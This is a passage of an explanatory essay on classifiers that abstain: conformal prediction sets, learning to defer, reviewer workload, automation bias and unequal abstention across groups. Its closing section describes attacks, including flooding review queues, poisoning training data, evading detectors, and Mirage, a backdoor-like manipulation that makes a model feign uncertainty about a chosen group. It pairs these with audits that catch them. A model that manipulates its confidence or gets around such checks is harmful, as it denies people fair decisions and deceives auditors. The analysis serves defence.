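This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original scores, so the set contains the correct label. Ties can only make this more likely.

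The argument holds for any classifier, even a badly overconfident one, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The data only need to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely.

Researchers call the share of sets that contain the correct label "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer because "coverage" also means the share of cases a system answers. The promised 90% is again an average over possible samples. With 99 labelled cases, the true hit rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

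### Turning a set into an abstention

The obvious way to use these sets is for the system to answer when the set has one label and abstain otherwise. When it abstains, a reviewer can still see from the set which labels the system has ruled out, such as dismissal.

Single-label answers can be less than 90% accurate even when the overall hit rate is 90%. For example, if there are 100 claims to label "overpaid" or "not overpaid" and 50 of the sets contain both labels, those 50 can't be wrong. All ten permitted misses then fall among the 50 single-label sets, so 20% of those single-label answers are wrong.

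Sets can also be empty, which always counts as a miss. With two labels, the general relationship is:

error rate of single-label sets = (overall miss rate − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single-label sets

If eight of the 100 sets are empty and the other 92 have one label, two of those 92 answers are wrong, an error rate of 2.2%. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) found that earlier papers had used several different formulas for this error rate. Even the nearly correct one left out the extra uncertainty that comes from calibrating on a limited sample.

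They interpret a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign that the case is unfamiliar. With the simple score used above, that reading can mislead. If the cut-off keeps only labels with a probability of at least 60%, a claim scored 50–50 gets an empty set, though it may be a very familiar kind of claim. The mistyped $5,000 wage gets a single label because the classifier is almost certain about it.

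*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs sets that more often contain exactly one label, at the same hit rate. This can improve accuracy as well as convenience. If there are no empty sets and the share of single-label sets rises from 50% to 80%, the same ten misses per 100 cases make up 12.5% of the single-label answers instead of 20%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to set the size of their sets, so that the guarantee applies to the accepted cases.

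Some guarantees count an abstention as a success. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a guarantee that an AI agent's set of answers either contains an acceptable one or leads to an abstention. This guarantee holds even for an agent that never produces an acceptable answer, so a buyer also needs to know how often the agent abstains.

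### Medical questions with a fact removed

In January 2026, Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction to compare what language models chose with how uncertain their probabilities were. Their main public test had 1,007 questions based on American medical licensing exams. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question without its most informative clue. They calibrated the prediction sets on 30% of the questions, with a target hit rate of 90%, and tested them on the rest.

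The next table gives average set sizes measured without step-by-step reasoning or solved examples. The original questions had five options, and abstention was added as a sixth.

| Model | Set size, original question | Set size, clue removed and abstention offered | Chose to abstain in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3% |
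| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 | 4.7 | 49% |

The extra option accounts for only part of the growth, since GPT-4.1's sets grew from 1.9 to 2.7 when the researchers removed the clue without offering abstention. Most of these models were therefore less certain in their probabilities, but they hardly ever chose to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception and abstained 71% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. But it also abstained on 38% of the complete questions, so it was not responding only to missing information.

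The prompt probably discouraged abstention. It told the models that one option was correct and instructed them to "make your best effort" to select it. In a small check on Qwen models, human annotators thought abstaining was right for 38 of 49 altered questions, but the models abstained on only five of those 38.

A hospital could treat any set with several options as an abstention, whatever the model chose. The study doesn't test that rule directly. A preliminary version, *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025), reported an encouraging sign that sets tended to be larger when the model's answer was wrong.

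The rule would have failed for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, whose sets contained all five options for every original question. The model was probably putting nearly all its probability on one option. If it gives the correct answer almost no chance on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the cut-off must be loose enough to keep every option. The guarantee still holds, but the hospital would have to review every case. The models are also fairly old. The newest GPT model in the study dates from April 2025.

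### What the average hides

Suppose 900 of 1,000 files are complete and 100 lack weekly wages. If the sets contain the correct label for 850 of the complete files and 50 of the incomplete ones, the overall hit rate is 90%, but the rate for claimants with missing wages is only 50%. The 300-case limit has the same weakness because it applies to all answered cases together, not to each kind separately.

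Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple recipe tends to miss too often on hard groups and too rarely on easy ones. They recommend adaptive prediction sets, which score a label by adding its probability to those of all the more likely labels. If the classifier gives "layoff" a probability of 0.55 and "resignation" 0.40, "resignation" scores 0.95. This usually spreads the misses more evenly, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

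Calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee for each group, whether the groups are kinds of file, social groups or the labels themselves. With a 10% target, each group needs at least nine labelled cases, and in practice many more. With fewer than nine, the method has to keep every label. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) points out that when data are limited, a single overall guarantee is easier to achieve with small, informative label sets.

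Missing facts create too many groups for this approach, because each pattern of gaps would need its own calibration cases. Zaffran and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, studied this problem for numerical predictions. They proved that the guarantee holds overall with almost any method of filling in the gaps, but found that it can fail badly for files missing particular facts.

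Their remedy is to create the same gap in the calibration data. When a new file lacks weekly wages, the system deletes that value from its complete calibration files, fills it in as it does for the new file, and calibrates on the result. Each complete file can therefore be used for many patterns of missing data. The medical study likewise removed a clue from both the calibration and test questions, and the prediction sets grew.

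This works only if the gap carries no information about the answer. If people with second jobs tend to skip the second-job question, deleting answers at random gives the wrong mix of claimants. The agency would then need real files with that question left blank, and someone would have to find the correct answers.

### Whose label counts as correct

For every guarantee in this section, an error is a mismatch with the recorded label. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* addresses recorded labels that are wrong. But when annotators disagree, there may be no single correct label.

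When prediction sets are calibrated on majority votes, the error-rate guarantee is valid only for matching the majority. For example, 60% of annotators might remove each of a group of posts, while a classifier trained on majority votes gives "remove" a probability of 99%. After calibration on majority votes, its prediction sets for these posts contain only "remove" and seem almost always right, even though 40% of annotators would disagree with each answer.

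In *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz and colleagues (2023) proposed calibrating on labels drawn at random from the range of expert opinion. In the example, about 40% of the calibration posts would then have the label "keep", to which the classifier assigns a probability of only 1%. The 90th percentile of the scores would rise to 0.99, so the sets for these posts would contain both labels and the system would abstain, which is reasonable for posts that divide people. The method requires several opinions for each calibration case, and the operator still has to decide whose opinions to collect.

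### When the cases change

A guarantee applies to cases like those used to calculate it. Suppose a system is wrong on 0.5% of ordinary salary records and 10% of records from fishing crews. If fishing crews are 5% of the answered cases, the overall error rate is just under 1%. If they become 30%, it rises to about 3.4%, even though neither kind of record has become harder to classify.

If the agency knows how the mix has changed, it can give the fishing records more weight when it calibrates. The guide by Angelopoulos and Bates covers this kind of shift. Reweighting assumes that each kind of record still has the same labels in the same proportions, so it would not help after a change in the law. It also can't help with a kind of record that the calibration data don't contain.

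A separate check can screen out some unfamiliar inputs. Learn then Test describes an experiment that calibrated an outlier detector and a set of labels together on 8,000 small photographs. The calibration limited false alarms on familiar photographs to 5% and missed labels on the accepted ones to 1%, with 90% confidence that both limits held. The detector also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 photographs from a different collection, but that rate was measured on one collection and isn't guaranteed for any other.

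An operator can also keep testing the system after deployment. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the error rate among answered cases in a recent window. It divides an upper limit on the share of all cases that the system answered wrongly by a lower limit on the share it answered. If those are 2% and 50%, the error rate among answered cases is at most 4%. The limit remains valid however often the operator checks it, so the operator can tighten the threshold whenever the limit rises.

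This monitoring needs correct labels for recent cases that the system answered. Reviewers normally label only the cases it withholds, which are different and usually harder. The agency therefore also has to send reviewers a random sample of the confident answers, which is work the system was meant to save them.

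## What happens to the withheld cases

An operator can deal with a withheld case by requesting the missing fact, passing the file to a person or leaving the matter undecided.

### Choosing which fact to request

Take the claimant who left the second-job question blank. At the costs used earlier, a $10 review was the cheapest choice, but the agency could write to the claimant first:

value of asking = lowest expected cost now − average, over the possible answers, of the lowest expected cost after that answer

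If the claimant answers "no", the agency can close the claim at an expected cost of $2. If the answer is "yes", the 90% chance of an overpayment is still below the 95% needed for a demand, so the file goes to review for $10. With a 30% chance of a second job, the average cost is 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $10 = $4.40. Asking is worth $5.60, so the agency should ask if the letter and the wait cost less than that.

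A question is worthless if no answer to it would change the decision, even if an answer could change the probability a great deal. Suppose one answer in ten would raise the chance of an overpayment from 30.5% to 71%, and the rest would lower it to 26%. The agency reviews every file between 25% and 95%, so it would pay $10 for a review whatever the answer. Missing facts are also not worth requesting in a determinable case.

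Estimating the value of each question separately can miss pairs of questions that are useful together. For example, knowing only when a job ended or only when a benefit claim began may not help, but knowing both dates shows whether the job and the claim overlapped.

Some people won't reply to the letter. If 40% don't, and their silence is no evidence either way, the value of asking falls to $3.36 and their files go to review. Asking may also make up for only part of the missing information, as in the LexPilot tests.

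### 150 hours of review a day

A system that receives 10,000 cases a day and answers 85% of them withholds 1,500. At six minutes each, these take 150 hours to review. If each examiner can review files for six hours a day, the agency needs 25 examiners.

A small shortage of staff soon creates a large backlog. With only 140 hours available each day, the examiners clear 1,400 files and leave 100. After 250 working days, the backlog is 25,000 files, and a new file waits about 18 working days.

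If six minutes is the average for all files, it is too low for the withheld ones, because the system decides the easy ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in Germany spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The software tagged 59% of the scans as normal, but by these averages those scans took up only 46% of the reading time.

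Estimates of the work saved can overlook that people decide easy cases faster than hard ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that sorts wildlife photographs and passes about 1% of them to people. They estimated that it would cut human work from 302 hours a month to 3. The 302 hours appear to allow ten seconds for every photograph. With their own allowance of one second for each easy photograph, the work without the system would take about 33 hours.

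Long sessions also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses mammography data in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they find, falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

The last cases added to a review queue may still be worth checking. In the GEMINI breast-screening study, software flagged 1,345 cases for an extra human check, which found 11 cancers. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a stricter setting would have flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11. The other 449 checks found one cancer, led to ten more women being called back for tests, and took roughly seven hours of reading at the routine speed of 59 seconds per case. Most screening programmes would probably accept the extra recalls and reading time to find one more cancer.

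### Learning to defer

Chow's rule looks at how likely the classifier is to be right and treats the reviewer as equally good at everything. Learning to defer also estimates the reviewer's accuracy on each case. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives the cost that training tries to minimise:

cost when the system defers = (1 if the reviewer is wrong, otherwise 0) + cost of the review

cost when the system answers = 1 if the classifier is wrong, otherwise 0

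The system should defer a case to a reviewer when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $200, the reviewer's chance of being right has to be more than 5 percentage points higher.

| File | Classifier right | Reviewer right | Chow's rule, 95% threshold | Learning to defer |
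|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, unusual contract | 90% | 99% | Review | Review |
| Weekly wages missing | 60% | 62% | Review | Answer |
| Complete, ordinary job | 97% | 98% | Answer | Answer |

In the second row, the reviewer sees the same incomplete form as the classifier and can hardly do better. Releasing a label that is wrong 40% of the time makes sense only if the sole alternative is sending the case to the reviewer. Requesting the wages might be better than either, so the system should be able to choose that too.

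*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) covers systems that choose among several experts, each with a deferral penalty that can vary from case to case. Ordinary abstention is the special case with one expert and a fixed penalty. To train such a system, the developer needs past cases with both the correct label and the experts' decisions, which many organisations don't keep.

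Passing withheld cases to a second decision-maker can lower overall accuracy if the second is less accurate than the first on those cases. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports one setting in which passing the least confident tenth of a model's answers to another model, Gemma 4 31B, lowered overall accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. Gemma must have been about 12 percentage points less accurate than the first model on those cases.

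There is little evidence from real reviewers. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real human readings. They used 324 chest X-rays, each read by several radiologists, and pooled the radiologists' answers. The software alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. Learning to defer between them also reached only 92.0%.

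Adding a third choice, a radiologist who sees the software's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a person. The system did equally well when its only input was which of 14 conditions was in question, so it may have learned which reader suits each condition rather than which X-rays are hard. The test was also retrospective, so no radiologist knew that a system had deferred a case.

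### A field study in German breast screening

The much larger PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged scans it classified as normal with high confidence and left uncertain ones to the radiologists. If a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, it showed a warning.

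With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison was not randomised. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM supports confidence-based referral more than learning to defer, because the software didn't estimate the radiologists' accuracy. It also didn't remove any scans from their workload. The researchers calculated that if the scans tagged as normal had been cleared automatically, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. But automatic clearance would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans in the AI group.

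The study also shows why simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for real ones. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, an earlier simulation of the same approach, assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. In PRAIM, they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw, and those accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

### Whether to show reviewers the withheld label

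A system that withholds a label from the record can still show it to the reviewer as a suggestion. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues tested suggestions on ambiguous cases. The 108 participants read short descriptions and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the 30 descriptions were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

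On those ten, participants were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Correct suggestions therefore raised accuracy by 7 points, which was not a statistically significant difference, while wrong ones lowered it by 27. By these figures, suggestions would help on average only if more than about 79% of them were right, and if a system is right that often on ambiguous cases, there is less reason for it to abstain on them.

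About half of the participants who received suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them, so asking reviewers is a poor way to check for influence. Abstaining did not noticeably harm the system's reputation, as participants rated its competence and trustworthiness about the same in all three groups, though it was always right on the clear descriptions.

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of telling people that a model had deferred separately from the effect of showing them its prediction. They showed 198 people 80 wildlife photographs that the model had found difficult, half of which it had classified wrongly. With no message, people correctly judged whether an animal was present 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On the photographs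 the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is below chance.

Withholding the label didn't fully protect doctors, however. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in short case histories. Each patient had acute respiratory failure and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of them or none. The results below cover only the conditions the software had trouble with:

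| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but didn't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Software's predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld, with a notice | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without the software, but missed treatment stayed as high as when they were shown. Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The software still showed its predictions for the other conditions, which may also have drawn attention away from the one it withheld. All the clinicians did the cases without software first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline.

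The results of both experiments favour hiding a doubtful label, but they differ on whether a notice of deferral is enough. This probably depends on what else is on the screen. A notice that names the open question, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: please check", might work better than a general one, but neither experiment tested that.

The mix of cases in the queue can also mislead reviewers. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods send people a far larger share of the cases from whichever class was rare in training. In a chest X-ray dataset where the rare class made up 3% of the training cases, three methods deferred 38% to 48% of that class but only about 10% of all cases.

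In one experiment, 226 people classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. After a long run of identical answers, people shown an unbalanced mix were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, apparently because they expected a more even mix. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might help. Trained staff may behave differently, since studies of airport and cancer screening have found the opposite error, where people miss the rare class.

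### Advice that stops people saying "I don't know"

A reviewer may also need to abstain, because the file can be as incomplete for a person as it was for the system. AI advice makes people much less likely to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

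In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

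| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. Financial incentives led them to consult the AI slightly less (from 5.4 to 4.9 times in six questions in Study 2) and improved their accuracy, but did little to restore their willingness to say "I don't know".

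Confidence helps explain why, because at these stakes people gain by declining to answer only when their confidence is below 50%. With money at stake in Study 2, average confidence was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. People who believed the advice had no financial reason to decline, so a larger penalty might have changed more answers.

The advice was wrong by design, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. But withheld labels are often wrong too. An operator who shows them to reviewers risks losing a second chance to notice that the file doesn't settle the case. It seems wiser to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the label, with "not enough information" as an option.

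### Who gets withheld, and who gets the errors

Abstention can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, traced this to the shortcuts that classifiers learn. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

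Suppose such a shortcut works for group A and misleads the classifier about group B:

| | Group A, 900 people | Group B, 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 700 | 15 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Unsure and right | 130 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 50 | 25 |
| Accuracy if the system answers everyone | 92% | 45% |
| Accuracy if it withholds the unsure cases | 97% | 33% |
| Share withheld | 20% | 55% |

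The threshold raises overall accuracy from 87.5% to 93.5%, but for group B it withholds most of the right answers and keeps the confident mistakes. People in this group are also almost three times as likely to wait for a review.

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy was above 50% to begin with and lowers it if it was below. On five datasets of images and text, abstention always raised average accuracy. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, it lowered the worst-off group's accuracy. On a language task, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

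One remedy is to train the classifier to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset tested. But this training requires the group of every training case, which the developer may not know. Similar accuracy across groups also doesn't ensure that their cases are withheld equally often.

Classifiers' predictions are also often uncertain for small groups, because the training data contains few similar cases. O'Neill and Costello examined a census dataset in which 37% of non-white people belonged to sets of 25 or fewer identical records, compared with 9% of white people. Their classifier checks these small sets against the broader groups that contain them, and abstains only when the evidence rules out both labels. This avoids withholding cases merely because a group is small, but it relies on the broader group being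 a fair guide to the smaller one.

Another approach withholds both uncertain decisions and ones that look discriminatory. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), this narrowed the gaps in error rates between demographic groups in data on reoffending. But reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, so each case withheld for suspected unfairness leaves room for one fewer withheld for uncertainty.

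### Waiting, and leaving the matter undecided

A review can take an examiner six minutes but keep the claimant waiting 18 working days. If each day of waiting costs the claimant $2 in late fees and borrowing, the delay adds $36 to the $10 cost of the review. Chow's rule then lowers the confidence threshold from 95% to 77%. The labels are no more accurate than before, so adding examiners or making interim payments would be better than lowering the threshold. The agency may never notice the $36 because the claimant pays it, and an operator who profits from delay has a reason to withhold more cases.

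Urgent cases can be withheld more often than others. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), a fixed confidence cut-off withheld a larger share of malignant cases than of the sample as a whole. Reviewing withheld cases in order of arrival would make those patients wait behind people with less urgent cases. Reviewing only the withheld cases would also miss some cancers, since one version of the system confidently labelled 46 cancers negative.

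Some cases remain unresolved after all the questions and reviews, perhaps because an employer has closed and its records are gone. The agency must still either keep paying or stop, so it needs a default. Michigan's reviewers decided such cases in the claimants' favour. An agency can choose its default in advance, tell the claimant what it is and when it takes effect, and reopen the file if the missing record turns up.

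## Attackers and dishonest operators

The error limits and staffing estimates so far assume that nobody is trying to defeat the system. An outsider may want to get a wrong label past the confidence threshold or overwhelm the reviewers with withheld cases. The operator can also cheat by making the classifier unsure about people the operator would rather not serve.

### Attacks from outside

Some mistakes are confident enough to pass an abstention threshold, for example on inputs far from the training data, and an attacker can search for them. Finding one may be enough to raise the error rate sharply. A classifier that answers 8,500 ordinary claims a day and gets 1% wrong makes 85 errors. If someone finds one claim that it confidently mislabels and submits it 1,000 times that day, the classifier makes 1,085 errors in 9,500 answers, an error rate of 11.4%.

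Developers have tried to add detectors for hostile inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports ways around ten of them. Many of these detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know which one was in use.

An attacker can also overload the examiners by submitting fake files that score below the confidence threshold. In the earlier staffing example, 25 examiners could just keep up with 1,500 withheld files a day. If somebody adds 500 fake ones a day, the backlog after 20 working days is 10,000 files, and an honest claimant waits almost seven working days. The agency may then lower its threshold to clear the queue, which lets more wrong labels through.

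Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that release a label only if a separate check can prove that small changes to the input wouldn't change the label. An attacker who corrupted 1% of the training data could later cut the share of inputs passing this check by up to 95 percentage points. The existing defences they tried had little or no effect. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) warns that repeated false alarms may make moderators stop trusting a detector and eventually lead the company to drop it.

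Thresholds catch some attacks. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), manipulation got 7 of 79 harmful requests fully past the decision model Jev. Jev's confidence was below 70% on all seven, so a 70% threshold would have sent them to a reviewer. The same study made some other classifiers withhold 19% to 31% of harmless requests, up from 9% to 12%.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could train its classifier to give low-confidence predictions for them. The classifier then abstains, the lender sends the applicants into a slow review with demanding requirements, and many give up. This avoids outright refusals, which would show up in the lender's statistics. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this threat and demonstrates it with a training method called Mirage.

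Mirage lowers the classifier's confidence for a chosen group but keeps the correct label slightly ahead of the others. Suppose a classifier normally labels 100 targeted applicants with 94% confidence and is right about 94 of them. After the manipulation, it gives the same labels with 60% confidence. If the lender withholds decisions when confidence is below 80%, it withholds all 100.

An accuracy test uses only the labels, so it still gives 94%. Testing only the released decisions doesn't reveal the problem either, because these applicants aren't among them. A calibration check compares the 94% accuracy with the 60% confidence and finds a gap of 34 percentage points. An auditor can use this gap to tell this case from one where a group's cases are withheld more often because the classifier is less accurate for that group.

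Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on several datasets. The last column gives the calibration error in the confidence band that Mirage moved the targeted cases into.

| Task and targeted group | Share targeted | Group accuracy, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after | Error in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.9%, 2.9% | 11.4% |
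| Income above $50,000: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 1.1%, 2.3% | 9.2% |
| Age from photographs: white men | 22.9% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 6.7%, 17.3% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs: willow trees | 1.0% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 6.6%, 18.2% | 58.5% |

On the loan and income data, the overall error after the manipulation is still within the 1% to 3% that the researchers suggest an auditor might tolerate, so the auditor has to check each band separately. Even then, the figure for the loan data is only 11%, presumably because the band also contains applicants whose low confidence scores were not manipulated. An auditor who suspects that a lender is targeting a particular group should calculate the gap for that group alone.

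The overall figures may also make detection look easier than it is. Willows were 1% of the photographs, so changing their scores alone could raise the overall error by at most two percentage points. It rose by almost 12, so the retraining also disturbed the classifier's confidence in other photographs. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a network can have altered scores in one chosen region only, and such a network would be much harder to detect from the overall error.

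A lender could lower confidence by less, but the manipulation would then be less useful. When the researchers aimed for 90% confidence on the loan data instead of 60%, the error in the band fell to 4%, but the targeted applicants' scores overlapped far more with everyone else's. At the other extreme, when they aimed for complete uncertainty, accuracy for the targeted group fell to 51%, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

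### Checking the scores without seeing the model

A lender may refuse to hand over its model, and a dishonest one could invent the scores it reports. Confidential Guardian deals with this through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The lender commits to a model, which locks the model in without disclosing it.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
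3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the scores came from the committed model.
4. A further proof shows whether the gap between accuracy and confidence is below a public limit in every band. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The calibration test exposes a model that was trained to be unsure about some people. Proving that the lender ran the model correctly would not be enough, because such a model gives those people low confidence scores even when it is run correctly.

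For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop, or about an hour and 25 gigabytes for 9,000 cases. The much larger face model would need an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, or 18 days and 6 terabytes to check all 4,741 reference photographs one after another.

The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group, but the auditor may not know which group that is. Detection became much less reliable as the researchers removed those people from the reference data. Auditing loan decisions is harder still because nobody knows whether a person who never got a loan would have repaid it. If a lender has avoided a group for years, there may be few outcomes to test against.

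Rabanser and colleagues also assume that the model was well calibrated before the manipulation. A model that is miscalibrated for ordinary reasons can fail the same test, so they treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty. A dishonest lender can also pass, because a test on reference cases can't establish by itself that the lender uses the committed model on real applicants. A lender could also stop collecting a fact that it needs to judge certain applicants. The classifier's uncertainty about them would then be real, and a calibration check would show nothing wrong.

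### Rejecting is nearly as hard as labelling

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting a hostile input is not much easier than labeling it correctly when the attack makes limited changes to a genuine input.

Suppose a detector labels the original input correctly and, for every change up to size 2, either rejects the altered version or labels it correctly. It can then be used to build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every change up to size 1. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within distance 1 for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds, because the original is within distance 1 and the detector accepts it. The input found is at most 1 + 1 = 2 from the original,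 so its label is correct.

A similar argument turns a classifier that copes with changes of size 1 into a detector that copes with changes of size 2. In principle, the option to reject therefore only doubles the size of the changes a system can withstand. The search would take impossibly long on a real network, so the proof doesn't yield a usable classifier, nor does it show that detection is impossible.

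A claim about a detector is implausible if it implies a classifier far more accurate than any known. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on small photographs with changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best one known at the time reached 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors had similarly implausible implications. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attacks designed to get past them.

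### A guarantee for any input at all

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any input, not just altered versions of genuine ones. But the system must see a whole batch of inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

Suppose a benefit stops above a certain weekly wage, and a system has to learn the limit from past cases. The highest wage that qualified was $300 and the lowest that didn't was $320, so it estimates the limit as $310. The real limit is $304. Few ordinary wages fall between $304 and $310, so the system is very accurate. But an attacker who notices that it accepts $307 can submit thousands of claims at that wage. Each claim looks normal by itself, and the cluster is visible only when the claims are examined together. A rule fixed in advance that accepts one of them will accept them all.

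The method trains a classifier, then looks for another rule of the same type that fits all the training cases but disagrees with the classifier on many inputs in the batch. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule is left. For example, a limit of $304 fits all the past cases but gives the opposite answer to the classifier's at $307, so the system abstains on those claims.

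Few wrong answers can remain, because the true rule is one of the candidates. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the inputs it answers, the true rule would give different answers on them and the search would continue. The method also abstains on few ordinary inputs, since it never rejects a training case and new ordinary inputs resemble the training cases.

With n training cases and n inputs in the batch, two shares stay below the following limit with probability at least 1 − δ. They are the share of the batch answered wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs withheld:

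√[(2d ÷ n) × log₂(2n)] + (1 ÷ n) × log₂(1 ÷ δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules of this type can label in every possible combination. For a single wage limit, d is 1. With δ at 5%, the formula gives 5.4% for 10,000 cases and 0.65% for a million. For a large neural network, d is so big that the formula gives more than 100%, which is no guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that some rule of the chosen type labels every case correctly and that this rule doesn't change. It therefore doesn't cover incomplete or ambiguous forms where identical inputs have different correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong about a small share of cases, no method can guarantee combined errors and false rejections much below the square root of that share, which is roughly 10% when the share is 1%.

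The limit on rejections covers only inputs like the training cases, so it does not protect honest people whose cases are unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal rejections can be harmful, and advise collecting more diverse training data instead of using their method to make up for the lack of it.

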